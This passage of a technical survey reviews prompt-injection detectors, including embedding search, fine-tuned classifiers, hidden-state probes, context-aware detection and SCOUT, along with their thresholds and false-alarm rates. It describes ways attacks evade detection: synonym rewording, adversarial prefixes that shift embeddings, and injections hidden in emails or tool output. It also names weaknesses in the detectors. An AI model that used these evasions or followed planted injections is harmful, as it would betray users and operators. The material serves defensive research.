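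These figures are probably too favourable. Gakh and Bahsi chose the thresholds using the same 12,000 prompts they used to measure the results. All the attacks tried to extract the assistant's instructions, and the user typed them directly, so the test did not cover injections hidden in web pages or emails. The attacks were also fairly weak by later standards. Only about 2% worked on GPT-4o and 19% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now well out of date.

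In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (February 2026), Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues tested an embedding search by trying 74 prompts on each of six open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. With the search in place, about 25% to 30% of the attacks still succeeded on the larger models. The search did better than a filter based on keywords and patterns, but worse than having a second model review each answer.

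This result is weak evidence of how many attacks the search itself caught. A model can refuse an attack that gets past the search, so the search may have missed more than 30%. Jaiswal and colleagues also tested the models without defences on different, simpler prompts, so the two sets of success rates do not show how much the search helped. They did not report the encoder, the threshold or the false-positive rate. Many of the prompts were long, and the search apparently encoded each one whole, so dilution may explain some of the failures.

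*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) combines a search over known jailbreaks with a language model that looks for documented attack strategies. If both miss a jailbreak but a separate check catches it in the protected model's answer, the system adds the prompt to its store of known jailbreaks. When attacks repeated, this feedback alone raised the detection rate from 3.3% with an empty store to 80% after about 90 attacks.

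The gains depended on how much the attacks varied. Detection of four attacks built on fixed templates rose to nearly 100% after a few examples, but the system did much worse on TAP and PAIR, which use a language model to keep rewriting the prompt. The full system wrongly flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts. Checking an input took 6.8 seconds and cost about $0.006, mainly because the system calls a language model, which a plain embedding search does not need.

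### New attacks and harmless quotations

An embedding search can detect a new attack only if it resembles a known one, so rewording an attack can help it get through. When Chang and colleagues repeatedly replaced words in jailbreaks with synonyms, more of them got past the search. The system's overall detection rate still rose slightly, because it also used a language model, which recognised the underlying strategies.

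Some injections look like normal requests, such as "Forward this invoice to the accounts team". Storing one as a known injection would make the search flag many legitimate requests, because the embedding doesn't encode who wrote the sentence.

Harmless text that quotes an attack causes false positives. A security tutorial may contain the exact words of a stored injection, and a small chunk may include the quotation without the explanation around it. The chunk's embedding is then almost the same as the attack's. Larger chunks include more context, but the added text makes real injections harder to match, so no chunk size solves both problems. A defender can send each match and its surrounding paragraphs to a second check, such as a language model or a classifier trained on embeddings.

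Two other methods do not need a list of attacks. *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026) measures how far an input's embedding has moved from that of a clean prompt. This is easiest when the defender has a clean version of the input to compare, but defenders rarely have one for an unfamiliar web page. *CleanBase* (2026) searches a document collection for groups of files that are all unusually similar to one another, as files planted by the same attacker often are, but a single planted file would not form such a group.

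### Moving text within the embedding space

An attacker can also change an embedding deliberately. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, published in January 2026, describes how to place a malicious text near a particular question in the embedding space, so that an assistant's search tool retrieves the text when a user asks that question. The attack automatically tried many short prefixes and kept those that brought the text closest to the question. It needed only the embeddings that a paid service returns, not the encoder's weights. Each question took up to 150,000 requests, which cost between $0.21 and $0.76 depending on the service.

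Stronger encoders did not help. In one test, the attack almost always succeeded on all eight encoders, which ranged from an open model with 110 million parameters to one with 8 billion and included several commercial services. An attack counted as successful if the malicious text appeared among the top five results for the question.

An attacker could probably use the same method to evade a store of known injections, by moving the injection's embedding towards that of an ordinary passage and away from that of its stored copy. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* did not test this. A defender who searches small chunks will compare parts of the injection without the prefix, though the attacker might respond by spreading the added tokens through the text. In the retrieval test, spreading them still worked more than 80% of the time on five of the encoders, but only 6% of the time on OpenAI's, which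 is more sensitive to word order.

Keeping the choice of encoder private makes the attack harder. Prefixes built for the smallest of Alibaba's Qwen3 encoders succeeded only 10% of the time on OpenAI's encoder, but prefixes built for OpenAI's encoder worked 74% of the time on average across the encoders tested. A defender could also run two searches with unrelated encoders and flag a match in either. An attacker would then have to evade both searches, but the defender would have to handle false alarms from both.

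## Training a classifier to recognise injections

An embedding search measures how close an input comes to known attacks, whereas a classifier learns a boundary between attacks and harmless text from labelled examples of both. The classifier can therefore recognise an attack that is not close to any stored one. It can also learn that some texts near known attacks, such as questions about prompt injection, are harmless, provided the training data includes them. Adding a new attack requires retraining the classifier, but an embedding search needs only a new entry in its store.

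The simplest classifier, logistic regression, multiplies each number in a text embedding x by a weight and adds up the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant and p is the estimated probability that the text is an attack. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for the attacks and low for the harmless texts. The points where p is 0.5 form a flat boundary through the embedding space.

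### A large test of embedding classifiers

Ayub and Majumdar (2024) collected 553,185 prompts from six public datasets for *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*. Removing duplicates left 467,057 prompts, of which 109,934 (23.5%) were malicious. One dataset had supplied almost 97% of the original prompts, so the results mostly describe that dataset.

Ayub and Majumdar computed embeddings with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and two open encoders, gte-large and all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Two-dimensional plots of the embeddings showed no clear boundary between attacks and harmless prompts. They therefore expected logistic regression to do worse than methods that can learn an irregular boundary, and tested two of these. A random forest trains many decision trees, each of which sorts texts using yes-or-no tests on individual numbers in the embedding, and combines their predictions.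 XGBoost adds trees one at a time, training each to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

The classifiers were trained on 80% of the prompts, tested on the other 20%, and compared by AUC. AUC is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. It is also the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, with a tie counting as half. Suppose three attacks score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two harmless texts score 0.5 and 0.2. The attack scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

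| Encoder | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.637 | 0.726 | 0.764 |
| gte-large | 0.612 | 0.690 | 0.731 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.608 | 0.687 | 0.730 |

The learning method mattered more than the encoder, but even the best combination was far from reliable.

### Why the F1 scores are misleading

Ayub and Majumdar report an F1 score of 0.868 for their best classifier, compared with 0.709 to 0.860 for four public detectors. The detector from the company deepset has a precision of 0.762, a recall of 0.988 and an AUC of 0.500, three figures that cannot all be right if "positive" means "attack".

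Out of every 10,000 prompts, about 2,354 are attacks and 7,646 are harmless. A recall of 0.988 would mean the detector caught 2,326 of the attacks. With a precision of 0.762, it would have flagged 3,052 prompts, including 726 harmless ones, for a false-positive rate of 9.5%. A detector with that recall and false-positive rate must have an AUC of at least 0.89.

The figures do fit if harmless prompts count as positive. The detector then passed 7,554 of the 7,646 harmless prompts. With a precision of 0.762, it passed about 9,913 prompts in total, so about 2,359 of them were attacks. Allowing for rounding, the detector passed every attack, so one would expect an AUC of about 0.5.

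When harmless prompts are counted as the positive class, a program that calls every prompt harmless, and so detects no injections, has a precision of 0.765, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.867, which is almost the same as the headline score of 0.868.

Ayub and Majumdar's classifier was better than that, because they seem to have calculated its scores differently, as averages over both classes weighted by class size. If they also calculated its AUC from yes-or-no labels, the classifier caught about 56% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 3.6% of the harmless prompts, which gives a precision on attacks of about 0.83 and an F1 score of about 0.67. AUC is a fairer comparison, and the classifier's 0.764 is clearly better than the public detectors' 0.500 to 0.594. But if it misses more than four attacks in ten, it is a weak defence by itself.

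### Comparing a text with a clean version

*Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (ZEDD), presented in 2025, measures the cosine distance between the embeddings of a text and its clean counterpart. A large distance suggests an injection.

The test data came from LLMail-Inject, a collection of emails that people wrote to attack an email assistant. GPT-3.5 rewrote each email without the attack, and the researchers also produced pairs in which both texts were clean. They fine-tuned four encoders on some of these labelled pairs, so the method is "zero-shot" only after this training. To set the threshold, a program fits two bell curves to the drift scores, one for clean pairs and one for injected pairs, and finds where the curves cross. The threshold is also meant to flag about half of all pairs and no more than 3% of the clean ones.

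On 51,603 new pairs, accuracy was 90.8% with the smallest encoder and 95.3% to 95.6% with the others. The false-positive rate was between 1.7% and 2.3% for three encoders but 5.5% for Llama 3, despite the 3% cap. These results are probably too favourable, because half the test pairs contained injections, which is exactly the share the program aimed to flag. Some figures also conflict. The smallest encoder has an overall recall of 81.8%, but its recall on every type of attack was at least 86.2%.

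A bigger problem is that a new email has no clean counterpart. The defender could ask a language model to write one, as the researchers did, but that model would have to find the injection, and the defender could then give the assistant the clean version and skip the comparison. The injection might also take over the rewriting model. Even in the test, some "clean" emails still told the assistant to send a message to the attacker's address, because GPT-3.5 had removed only the odd punctuation and fake markers around the instruction. The encoders may therefore have partly learned to detect strange formatting.

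Drift is more practical when a trusted earlier version exists, such as a company's own template or yesterday's copy of a page, but the defender would still have to distinguish injections from ordinary edits.

### Fine-tuned text classifiers

An embedding classifier leaves the encoder unchanged, but fine-tuning also adjusts the encoder's weights, so the model can learn which wording distinguishes attacks. Many such detectors start from DeBERTa, a family of small Microsoft models better suited to labelling text than writing it. The security company ProtectAI released one in 2023 and later a second version with different training data and settings. PIGuard, from 2025, was designed to avoid over-defence.

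Meta's Prompt Guard 2 comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. According to *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the training data combined public datasets of attacks and harmless text with synthetic injections and attacks that testers had used against earlier versions. Meta also changed the tokenizer to resist inserted spaces and broken-up words. Both sizes read at most 512 tokens at a time, so longer texts have to be split.

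The most important change was to the training objective. The network gives each text two raw scores, f₀ for harmless and f₁ for malicious, from which one can calculate an energy:

E = −log(e^f₀ + e^f₁)

Scores of 2 and −1 give an energy of about −2. Scores of 12 and −1 give an energy of about −12, which indicates extreme confidence. Meta adds a penalty when a harmless training example has a very negative energy. This discourages the network from memorising the harmless examples, since memorising them would help little with new kinds of harmless text.

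In Meta's private test of jailbreak detection, the larger model had an AUC of 0.998, compared with 0.987 for the first Prompt Guard, and its recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 97.5%, up from 21.2%. AUC can obscure large differences at the thresholds people use because it averages over all thresholds, including many that would block far too much harmless text. The 22-million-parameter version had a recall of 88.7% and took 19 milliseconds per 512 tokens on an Nvidia A100 processor, compared with 92 milliseconds for the larger model. The smaller version is weaker in languages other than English.

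Prompt Guard 2 looks only for explicit attempts to override earlier instructions. Meta dropped the first version's separate label for embedded instructions because it was too broad to be useful. A sentence in a web page that simply asks the assistant to forward an invoice is therefore outside its scope. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) found that Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% of indirect injections and wrongly flagged only 0.4% of harmless inputs. The second version of ProtectAI's classifier caught 8% of indirect injections and wrongly flagged 4.2% of harmless inputs.

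Tests on agents give different results. In the AgentDojo benchmark, an agent performs tasks such as making bank payments while some of its tools return text containing injections. Meta reports that Prompt Guard 2 prevented 81.2% of the attacks and ProtectAI's model prevented 22.2%, when each was allowed to reduce the agent's usefulness by 3%. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, found nearly the opposite.

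| Defence | Clean tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 59.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 62.6% | 56.1% |
| ProtectAI's model | 47.4% | 7.9% |
| PIGuard | 44.5% | 0.0% |

The threshold probably explains much of the disagreement. Meta compared the detectors at the same loss of usefulness, whereas ProtectAI's model reduced the usefulness of Liu and colleagues' agent by 18 percentage points. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer tasks and different tools, the agent completed no clean tasks when ProtectAI's model filtered its inputs.

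### Reading the protected model's internal state

Some detectors avoid the mismatch that TokenBreak exploits by using the protected model's own calculations. Attention-based detectors measure which parts of the input the model draws on as it prepares its answer. Attention Tracker, for example, treats a shift of attention away from the developer's instruction as a sign of an injection. Other detectors, known as probes, are classifiers trained on the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next.

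Fomin trained a logistic regression classifier on hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B, using about 105,000 texts from 18 datasets. Each state came from the last layer at the end of the user's message. In a standard test, where training and test texts came from the same datasets, the classifier's AUC was 0.996.

Fomin then left out one dataset at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the missing one. The AUC fell to 0.912, and on three other models it fell by between 0.080 and 0.165. The differences between datasets were even larger. When InjecAgent was left out, the probe on Llama caught 98.9% of its attacks, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

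The likely cause is that the classifier partly learns to recognise the datasets. Six of them contained only attacks and five only harmless texts, so formatting peculiar to one of these datasets also predicts the label. A separate classifier could identify a text's dataset from the same hidden states 89.1% of the time. Fomin tried seven ways to reduce the effect, and the best improved accuracy by only 0.7 points. Removing the directions in the hidden states that best predicted the dataset raised accuracy on one set of malicious emails by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4 points, evidently because those directions also carry information about the attack.

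This problem could affect any classifier trained on a mixture of public datasets, so a defender should always test the classifier on whole datasets that were left out of training. Even a classifier that does well on those datasets may fail against an attacker who adapts to it.

The probe was nevertheless better than several alternatives at catching indirect injections. At a threshold that flagged 3.7% of harmless texts, it caught 53.1% of the indirect injections, while Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% with far fewer false alarms. For closed models, whose hidden states customers cannot read, Fomin suggests running a smaller open model alongside, but the detector then reads the smaller model's hidden states instead of the protected model's.

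### Judging each sentence in context

Most detectors use only the text they are checking, but whether "Send the payment to this account" is an injection may depend on what the user asked for. In August 2026, Liu and colleagues introduced context-aware detection (CAD), which also uses the user's request and checks the text one sentence at a time.

Let φ(t) be the embedding of a text t, q the user's request, s the whole document and s₋ⱼ the document without sentence j. CAD describes the sentence sⱼ with two lists of numbers:

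φ(sⱼ) and φ(q, s) − φ(q, s₋ⱼ)

The first list represents the sentence by itself, and the second shows how much the sentence changes the meaning of the request and document together. This change is a kind of drift, but CAD measures it by comparing the text with and without the sentence, so it doesn't need a clean version from elsewhere. A small neural network turns the two lists into a probability. If the probability exceeds 0.5, CAD removes the sentence and passes the rest of the document to the agent.

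A document with 40 sentences requires 81 embeddings, two per sentence and one for the complete text. But the encoder is small, and CAD lengthened the agent's total running time on AgentDyn by only 5% on average. When a sentence contains both an instruction and useful information, CAD has to keep or remove the whole sentence.

With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, CAD reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attacks from 59.6% to zero. The agent completed 57.6% of clean tasks, compared with 65.8% without a defence. AgentDyn is the fairer test, because a language model wrote CAD's training data from examples in the same three parts of AgentDojo. On AgentDyn, CAD reduced the attack success rate from 50.0% to 3.5%, but the share of clean tasks completed also fell, from 46.7% to 36.7%. On these longer tasks, CAD removed too much harmless text when it lacked context. The agent completed 28.3%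 of clean tasks when CAD was not given the user's request, and 16.7% when it was not given the surrounding sentences.

Liu and colleagues also tried two forms of adversarial training, which adds altered attacks to the training data so that the classifier learns to recognise them too. The first form slightly changes the numbers that represent a malicious sentence, in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. This method takes very little computing, but the changed numbers need not correspond to any real sentence. In the second form, a language model rewrites each injection up to three times in each of seven styles while keeping its goal.

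In both forms, the training objective is

L = α L_altered + (1 − α) L_original

where L_altered and L_original are the classifier's errors on the altered and original examples, and α sets their relative weight. The table shows results against attacks that another model rewrote over six rounds in response to the defence.

| α and form of training | AgentDojo: clean tasks completed | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: clean tasks completed | AgentDyn: attack success |
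|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no adversarial training) | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |
| 0.001, altered numbers | 58.3% | 7.6% | 27.3% | 10.7% |
| 0.001, paraphrases | 58.8% | 8.1% | 27.8% | 10.4% |
| 0.01, altered numbers | 49.4% | 4.2% | 24.7% | 6.9% |
| 0.01, paraphrases | 50.5% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 6.5% |
| 0.05, altered numbers | 44.0% | 2.1% | 7.0% | 2.9% |
| 0.05, paraphrases | 41.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |

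The two forms gave similar results, which is surprising because the altered numbers may not represent real text. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that established methods for defending image classifiers and other systems could also work here. Both forms have a drawback, though, as the agent became almost useless on AgentDyn at α = 0.05.

The effect of lower settings on clean tasks is harder to judge. On AgentDyn, the share of clean tasks completed dropped by nearly ten points at α = 0.001, even though altered examples had almost no weight. Much of that drop probably comes from differences between training runs or from the extra training itself. Raising α from 0.001 to 0.01 reduced attack success by about four points and clean-task completion by another two or three, which seems a reasonable trade-off. The best setting also depends on the application, since the training helped a lot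 on banking tasks but little on GitHub tasks.

### Choosing detectors for each input

Different detectors miss different attacks. *Send a SCOUT First* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) describes SCOUT, a method for predicting which detectors will be right about a particular input. SCOUT starts with 400 labelled example texts and a record of each detector's answer and running time on every one. When a new input arrives, SCOUT finds the ten examples with the most similar attack structure. A small language model then uses their records to predict whether each detector will be correct.

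SCOUT then runs the detectors it predicts will be correct and takes a weighted vote. Suppose two detectors with weights of 0.9 and 0.6 flag the input and one with a weight of 0.5 passes it. The vote for "attack" is 1.5 out of 2.0, or 75%. If the operator requires 87.5% agreement, SCOUT normally sends the input to a large language model for a decision, but it keeps the vote's verdict if it predicts that the large model will be wrong. Requiring more agreement sends more inputs to the large model, which takes longer.

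Zhang and colleagues tested SCOUT on 255 attacks and 195 harmless texts.

| Detector | Attacks missed | Harmless texts flagged | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on embeddings | 25.5% | 44.1% | 10 s |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 23.1% | 32.8% | 9 s |
| PIGuard | 9.8% | 63.6% | 203 s |
| Attention Tracker | 6.7% | 70.3% | 24 s |
| AlignSentinel (attention) | 44.3% | 19.5% | 26 s |
| InstructDetector (hidden states) | 54.9% | 33.8% | 27 s |
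| GPT-4o on every input | 11.8% | 2.1% | 656 s |
| SCOUT with GPT-4o | 6.3% | 7.2% | 395 s |

SCOUT missed 16 attacks and wrongly flagged 14 harmless texts, while GPT-4o alone missed 30 and wrongly flagged four. SCOUT's accuracy was slightly higher (93.3% against 92.4%) because more than half the test inputs were attacks. In normal traffic, where attacks are rare, its extra false alarms would outnumber the extra attacks it caught.

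Choosing detectors individually accounted for less than half of the improvement. A simpler system that gave every detector an equal vote and sent disagreements to GPT-4o missed 7.8% of attacks, only about four more attacks than SCOUT. SCOUT's main advantage over this system, which took 516 seconds, was speed.

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model to label inputs directly. It was 97.3% accurate on their own benchmark, better than SCOUT, but caught only 25% to 47% of attacks on three others, a failure similar to the one Fomin measured. SCOUT did better on those three. With GPT-4o as the judge, it missed fewer attacks than GPT-4o alone on two of them. On the third, which tests conflicts between instructions of different rank, SCOUT missed 13.8% and GPT-4o alone missed 0.8%. Zhang and colleagues did not test attacks designed to make SCOUT choose the wrong detectors.

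### Requirements, costs and blind spots

The times below are rough guides, because the tests used different texts and equipment.

| Kind of detector | What it needs | Cost per input | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding classifier | An encoder and labelled examples of attacks and harmless text | About 20 milliseconds | Attacks unlike the training data, and short injections in long passages |
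| Embedding drift (ZEDD) | A trusted clean version of each text | Two embeddings, plus the work of obtaining the clean version | Instructions that remain in the "clean" version |
| Fine-tuned text classifier | Many labelled examples, or a ready-made model | 19 to 92 milliseconds per 512 tokens for Prompt Guard 2 | Injections worded as ordinary requests |
| Attention or hidden-state detector | Access to a model's internals, and usually new training for each model | About 50 to 60 milliseconds | Attacks from unfamiliar sources, to a degree that varies by model |
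| Context-aware detection (CAD) | The user's request and the full document | Two embeddings per sentence, plus one | Instructions mixed into useful sentences, which it can remove only with the whole sentence |
| SCOUT | Several detectors, 400 labelled examples, a trained predictor and a large language model | About 0.9 seconds | Attacks that most of its detectors misjudge in the same way |

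## Setting the alarm threshold and counting false alarms

Most detectors give each input a score, and the defender chooses the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but flags more harmless text. The best setting depends on how rare attacks are and how much harm each false alarm does.

### Working out a tolerable false-positive rate

Suppose an assistant reads a million inputs a month, 1,000 of which are attacks. A detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 950 attacks. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless inputs, so fewer than 9% of its alarms are real. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% and the same recall, it raises 999 false alarms, and 49% of its alarms are real.

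In general, if a share π of the inputs are attacks, a detector with recall r and false-positive rate f has

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Staff time sets a limit on f. If the staff can review A alarms out of N inputs, the highest rate they can handle is

f = (A − rπN) / ((1 − π)N)

A team that can review 2,000 alarms a month will spend 950 reviews on real attacks. That leaves 1,050 for false alarms, so the false alarm rate can be at most 1,050 / 999,000, or about 0.1%. If the team could review only 900 alarms, the real attacks alone would exceed its capacity, and software would have to handle some alarms without human review.

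Attacks can be much rarer than one in 1,000. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, or about one page in 124,000. The true share is probably higher, because their search could find only known phrases. The search wrongly flagged only one clean page in 112,000, yet fewer than half of the pages it flagged contained an injection. A detector with a 0.1% false-positive rate would raise about 1.2 million false alarms on the same 1.2 billion pages.

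Lowering the false-positive rate also lowers recall. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) measures this trade-off for its own detector, a Llama 3.1 8B model fine-tuned on 20,000 examples. The table applies the measured rates to the million inputs above.

| False-positive rate | Recall | Attacks caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 475 | 500 | 49% |
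| 0.1% | 65.3% | 653 | 999 | 40% |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | 878 | 4,995 | 15% |
| 1% | 94.8% | 948 | 9,990 | 9% |

Going from 0.05% to 0.1% adds about three false alarms for each extra attack caught. Going from 0.1% to 0.5% adds about 18, and going from 0.5% to 1% adds about 71. A defender can keep lowering the threshold until catching one more attack is no longer worth reviewing the added false alarms.

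The default threshold of 0.5 has no special merit. In a test by Jacob and colleagues, Meta's first Prompt Guard had a recall of 22.8% and a false-positive rate of 2.9% at that threshold. They had to raise the threshold to 0.99988 to bring the false-positive rate down to about 1%, which cut recall to 12.8%. Meta had reported a recall of 71% at a 1% false-positive rate on its own data, so a defender can't rely on a published threshold or the rates reported with it.

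To set a threshold, the defender runs the detector on labelled examples, calculates recall and the false-positive rate at many thresholds, and picks the threshold whose false-positive rate is closest to the target. Jacob and colleagues did this on their test data, so their figures may be slightly too favourable. They later recommended using separate data. The harmless sample must also be large. At a true false-positive rate of 0.1%, 10,000 harmless inputs produce ten false alarms on average, but the count can vary by chance from about four to 17.

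### NotInject and the words that cause false alarms

An average false-positive rate can hide a much higher rate on certain kinds of text. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) introduced NotInject, a dataset for measuring over-defence in injection detectors. They looked for words, such as "ignore", that were much more common in attacks than in harmless prompts. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 339 harmless prompts, split equally between those with one, two and three of these words.

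The first Prompt Guard flagged 336 of the 339 harmless prompts in NotInject. Deepset's detector flagged 95%, version 2 of ProtectAI's detector flagged 43%, and the commercial Lakera Guard flagged 12%. Llama Guard 3, a general safety model from Meta, flagged only one prompt, but it caught 28% of the attacks in Li and Liu's other tests. A program that never raised an alarm would get a perfect score on NotInject, so the score means little without the detector's recall.

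Li and Liu then tried to remove the bias from their own detector, InjecGuard, which they later renamed PIGuard. They gave the trained detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token is an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. They used GPT-4o-mini to write 1,000 harmless texts containing the flagged tokens, added these to the training data, and retrained the detector from scratch. Its false-positive rate on NotInject fell from 36% to 13%, and its recall rose from 76% to 77%. Fine-tuning the existing detector on the new texts reduced the false-positive rate only to 32%.

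But the same model wrote both the new training texts and the test prompts in much the same way, so the improvement may not extend to text from other sources. PIGuard also flagged most of the harmless texts in Zhang and colleagues' test of SCOUT.

Several newer safety models raise few false alarms on NotInject. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma flagged none of the prompts, while Granite flagged 1.8% of those with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. These models screen for harmful content in general, so their low rates don't show that they can recognise injections.

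Real security documents are harder to classify correctly. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) tested detectors on 2,386 harmless documents, including white papers and accounts of hacking contests, many of which quote or discuss attacks. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 model flagged 21.3% of them. A simple linear classifier flagged 51.9% at its default threshold and 12.3% at a stricter one. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) traces such errors to shortcuts that detectors and other defences learn, which are reacting to the position of text in the input, to trigger words and to the topic.

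### PIDS-Bench

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tests seven detectors on harmless text about security and other difficult input. Its main collection has 35,000 examples, slightly more than half of them attacks, split into 27,093 for training, 3,989 for choosing thresholds and 3,918 for testing. Its five stress sets are 1,472 harmless security prompts, 405 disguised attacks, 2,000 texts from specialist fields, 1,998 reformatted texts, and 2,297 examples balanced across six types of attack.

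Of the harmless security prompts, 872 came from public collections of chatbot conversations and instructions. Shire and Kim selected these by topic, regardless of whether any detector flagged them. The other 600 were hand-written to resemble attacks. A check of 200 prompts confirmed that 197 were harmless, and a second reviewer agreed with all but one of these judgements.

Shire and Kim trained three of the detectors: logistic regression on word frequencies, and fine-tuned versions of two small language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. The other four were public models at their default settings. For the three detectors they trained, the table shows results at a threshold of 0.5, averaged over five training runs.

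| Detector | F1 on ordinary test data | Public security prompts flagged | Hand-written security prompts flagged | Disguised attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% | 96.5% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% | 98.8% |
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% | 98.7% |
| ProtectAI's model | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% | 90.6% |
| Deepset's model | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% | 97.0% |
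| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% | 32.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% | 48.4% |

DeBERTa had the best F1 score but blocked almost a third of the public security prompts. It flagged only 1.2% of ordinary harmless text, so its overall false alarm rate depends on how often users discuss security. That rate is about 1.5% if 1% of harmless inputs are about security, and about 7% on a developer help desk where 20% are.

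Shire and Kim suggest that training specifically on injections causes over-defence. They base this on Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3, which they class as general safety models and which flagged fewer of the security prompts overall than Shire and Kim's own detectors did. The evidence is mixed. ProtectAI's model is an injection detector, yet it flagged the smallest share of public prompts. Meta also trained Prompt Guard 2 on injections and jailbreaks, so it is not really a general safety model.

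### Why moving the threshold did not help

Shire and Kim tried thresholds from 0 to 1 on their three trained detectors, looking for one that gave an F1 score of at least 0.95 while flagging at most 10% of the public security prompts. No threshold met both targets in any of the five training runs. Among thresholds that met the F1 target, the lowest average share of public security prompts flagged was 22.6% for DeBERTa, 24.1% for logistic regression and 27.7% for DistilBERT.

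The wrongly flagged prompts mostly had very high scores. In one DeBERTa run, 32% of the harmless security prompts scored at least 0.9, and 63% scored 0.1 or less. Rescaling the scores to make them more accurate as probabilities couldn't separate these prompts from attacks, because it doesn't change the order of the scores.

The limit is less strict if the defender accepts lower recall. DistilBERT could reach a false-positive rate of 5% on the full set of security prompts, but its recall then fell to 78.9%. Shire and Kim had to choose that threshold using the test labels, which a defender would not have. ProtectAI's model flagged fewer than 10% of the public prompts at its default threshold, but its F1 score reached only 0.929 at the threshold that worked best on the validation data.

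The best threshold also varied between training runs. Shire and Kim trained DeBERTa five times, changing only the random seed, and the thresholds with the highest validation F1 were 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904. The F1 scores were almost identical because F1 barely changed across a wide range of thresholds. F1 is therefore a poor guide to setting a threshold, since a small change in the false-positive rate can produce thousands of extra alarms in real traffic. With 999 harmless inputs for every attack, DeBERTa's precision would be only 7.0% and DistilBERT's 3.8%. It is safer to choose the threshold by a target false-positive rate and to repeat the measurement after every retraining.

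### Disguised attacks, code and legal text

The disguised attacks replaced letters with digits or look-alikes, or contained zero-width characters. Shire and Kim's detectors caught nearly all of them, but the training data included the same kinds of disguise, so the result is little evidence of how well they would catch new kinds. Prompt Guard 2 caught only 32.4% of the disguised attacks, but it caught only 36.9% of attacks in the ordinary test, so the disguises probably explain little of its low recall.

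Specialist text led to missed attacks in code and false alarms on legal documents. DistilBERT caught only 43.5% of attacks in code and flagged 2.9% of harmless code, while logistic regression caught 91.6% of the same attacks. On legal text, both detectors caught at least 96.8% of attacks but flagged about 25% of the harmless documents, which came from cases at the European Court of Human Rights. DistilBERT's false-positive rate on legal text varied widely between training runs, so 25% is only a rough estimate. On medical and financial text, neither detector flagged more than 1.2% of harmless examples.

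A separate threshold for legal text might reduce the false alarms, but attackers could then write injections in legal language to exploit it. Shire and Kim did not test this. For code, DistilBERT's main problem was missed attacks, and a stricter threshold would make it miss more.

Formatting can also raise the false-positive rate. Shire and Kim reformatted 333 of the harmless security prompts and ran DeBERTa on them. It flagged 72% when the prompts were inside a JSON record, 80% when they were surrounded by other text, and 92% when they had an added opening that resembled a system prompt. The rates for ordinary text in the same formats are probably much lower, since many of the original prompts already caused false alarms.

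### Training on hard harmless examples

A common remedy for over-defence is to also train the detector on harmless texts that resemble attacks. Shire and Kim added 419 hand-written examples to the training data and retrained DeBERTa and DistilBERT. DeBERTa's false-positive rate on the hand-written test prompts fell from 48.1% to 0.1%, and DistilBERT's fell from 48.4% to 1.2%.

On the public prompts, DeBERTa's rate hardly changed, from 31.4% to 31.0%. DistilBERT's fell from 46.1% to 39.0%, but this could be chance variation between training runs. A defender who tested only on hand-written prompts would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved. F1 stayed the same on ordinary data and fell by one to three points on specialist text.

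The detectors seem to have learned to recognise that style of harmless text. Some public prompts contain phrases that also occur in attacks, such as requests to act as a character or run a script. Before the extra training, DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of the public prompts with such phrases and 24.7% of the others. After Shire and Kim allowed for these phrases, the source of a prompt still had a smaller effect. Fomin similarly found that 28% of the most important features in a classifier depended on which datasets were in the training mixture.

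Shire and Kim also varied the number of added examples, training each detector five times at every size.

| Hard harmless examples added | Share of the original training set | Effect on false positives for public prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4% | Still far above 10% |
| 200 | 0.7% | No clear change from 100 |
| 300 | 1.1% | No clear change from 100 |
| 419 | 1.5% | No clear change from 100 |

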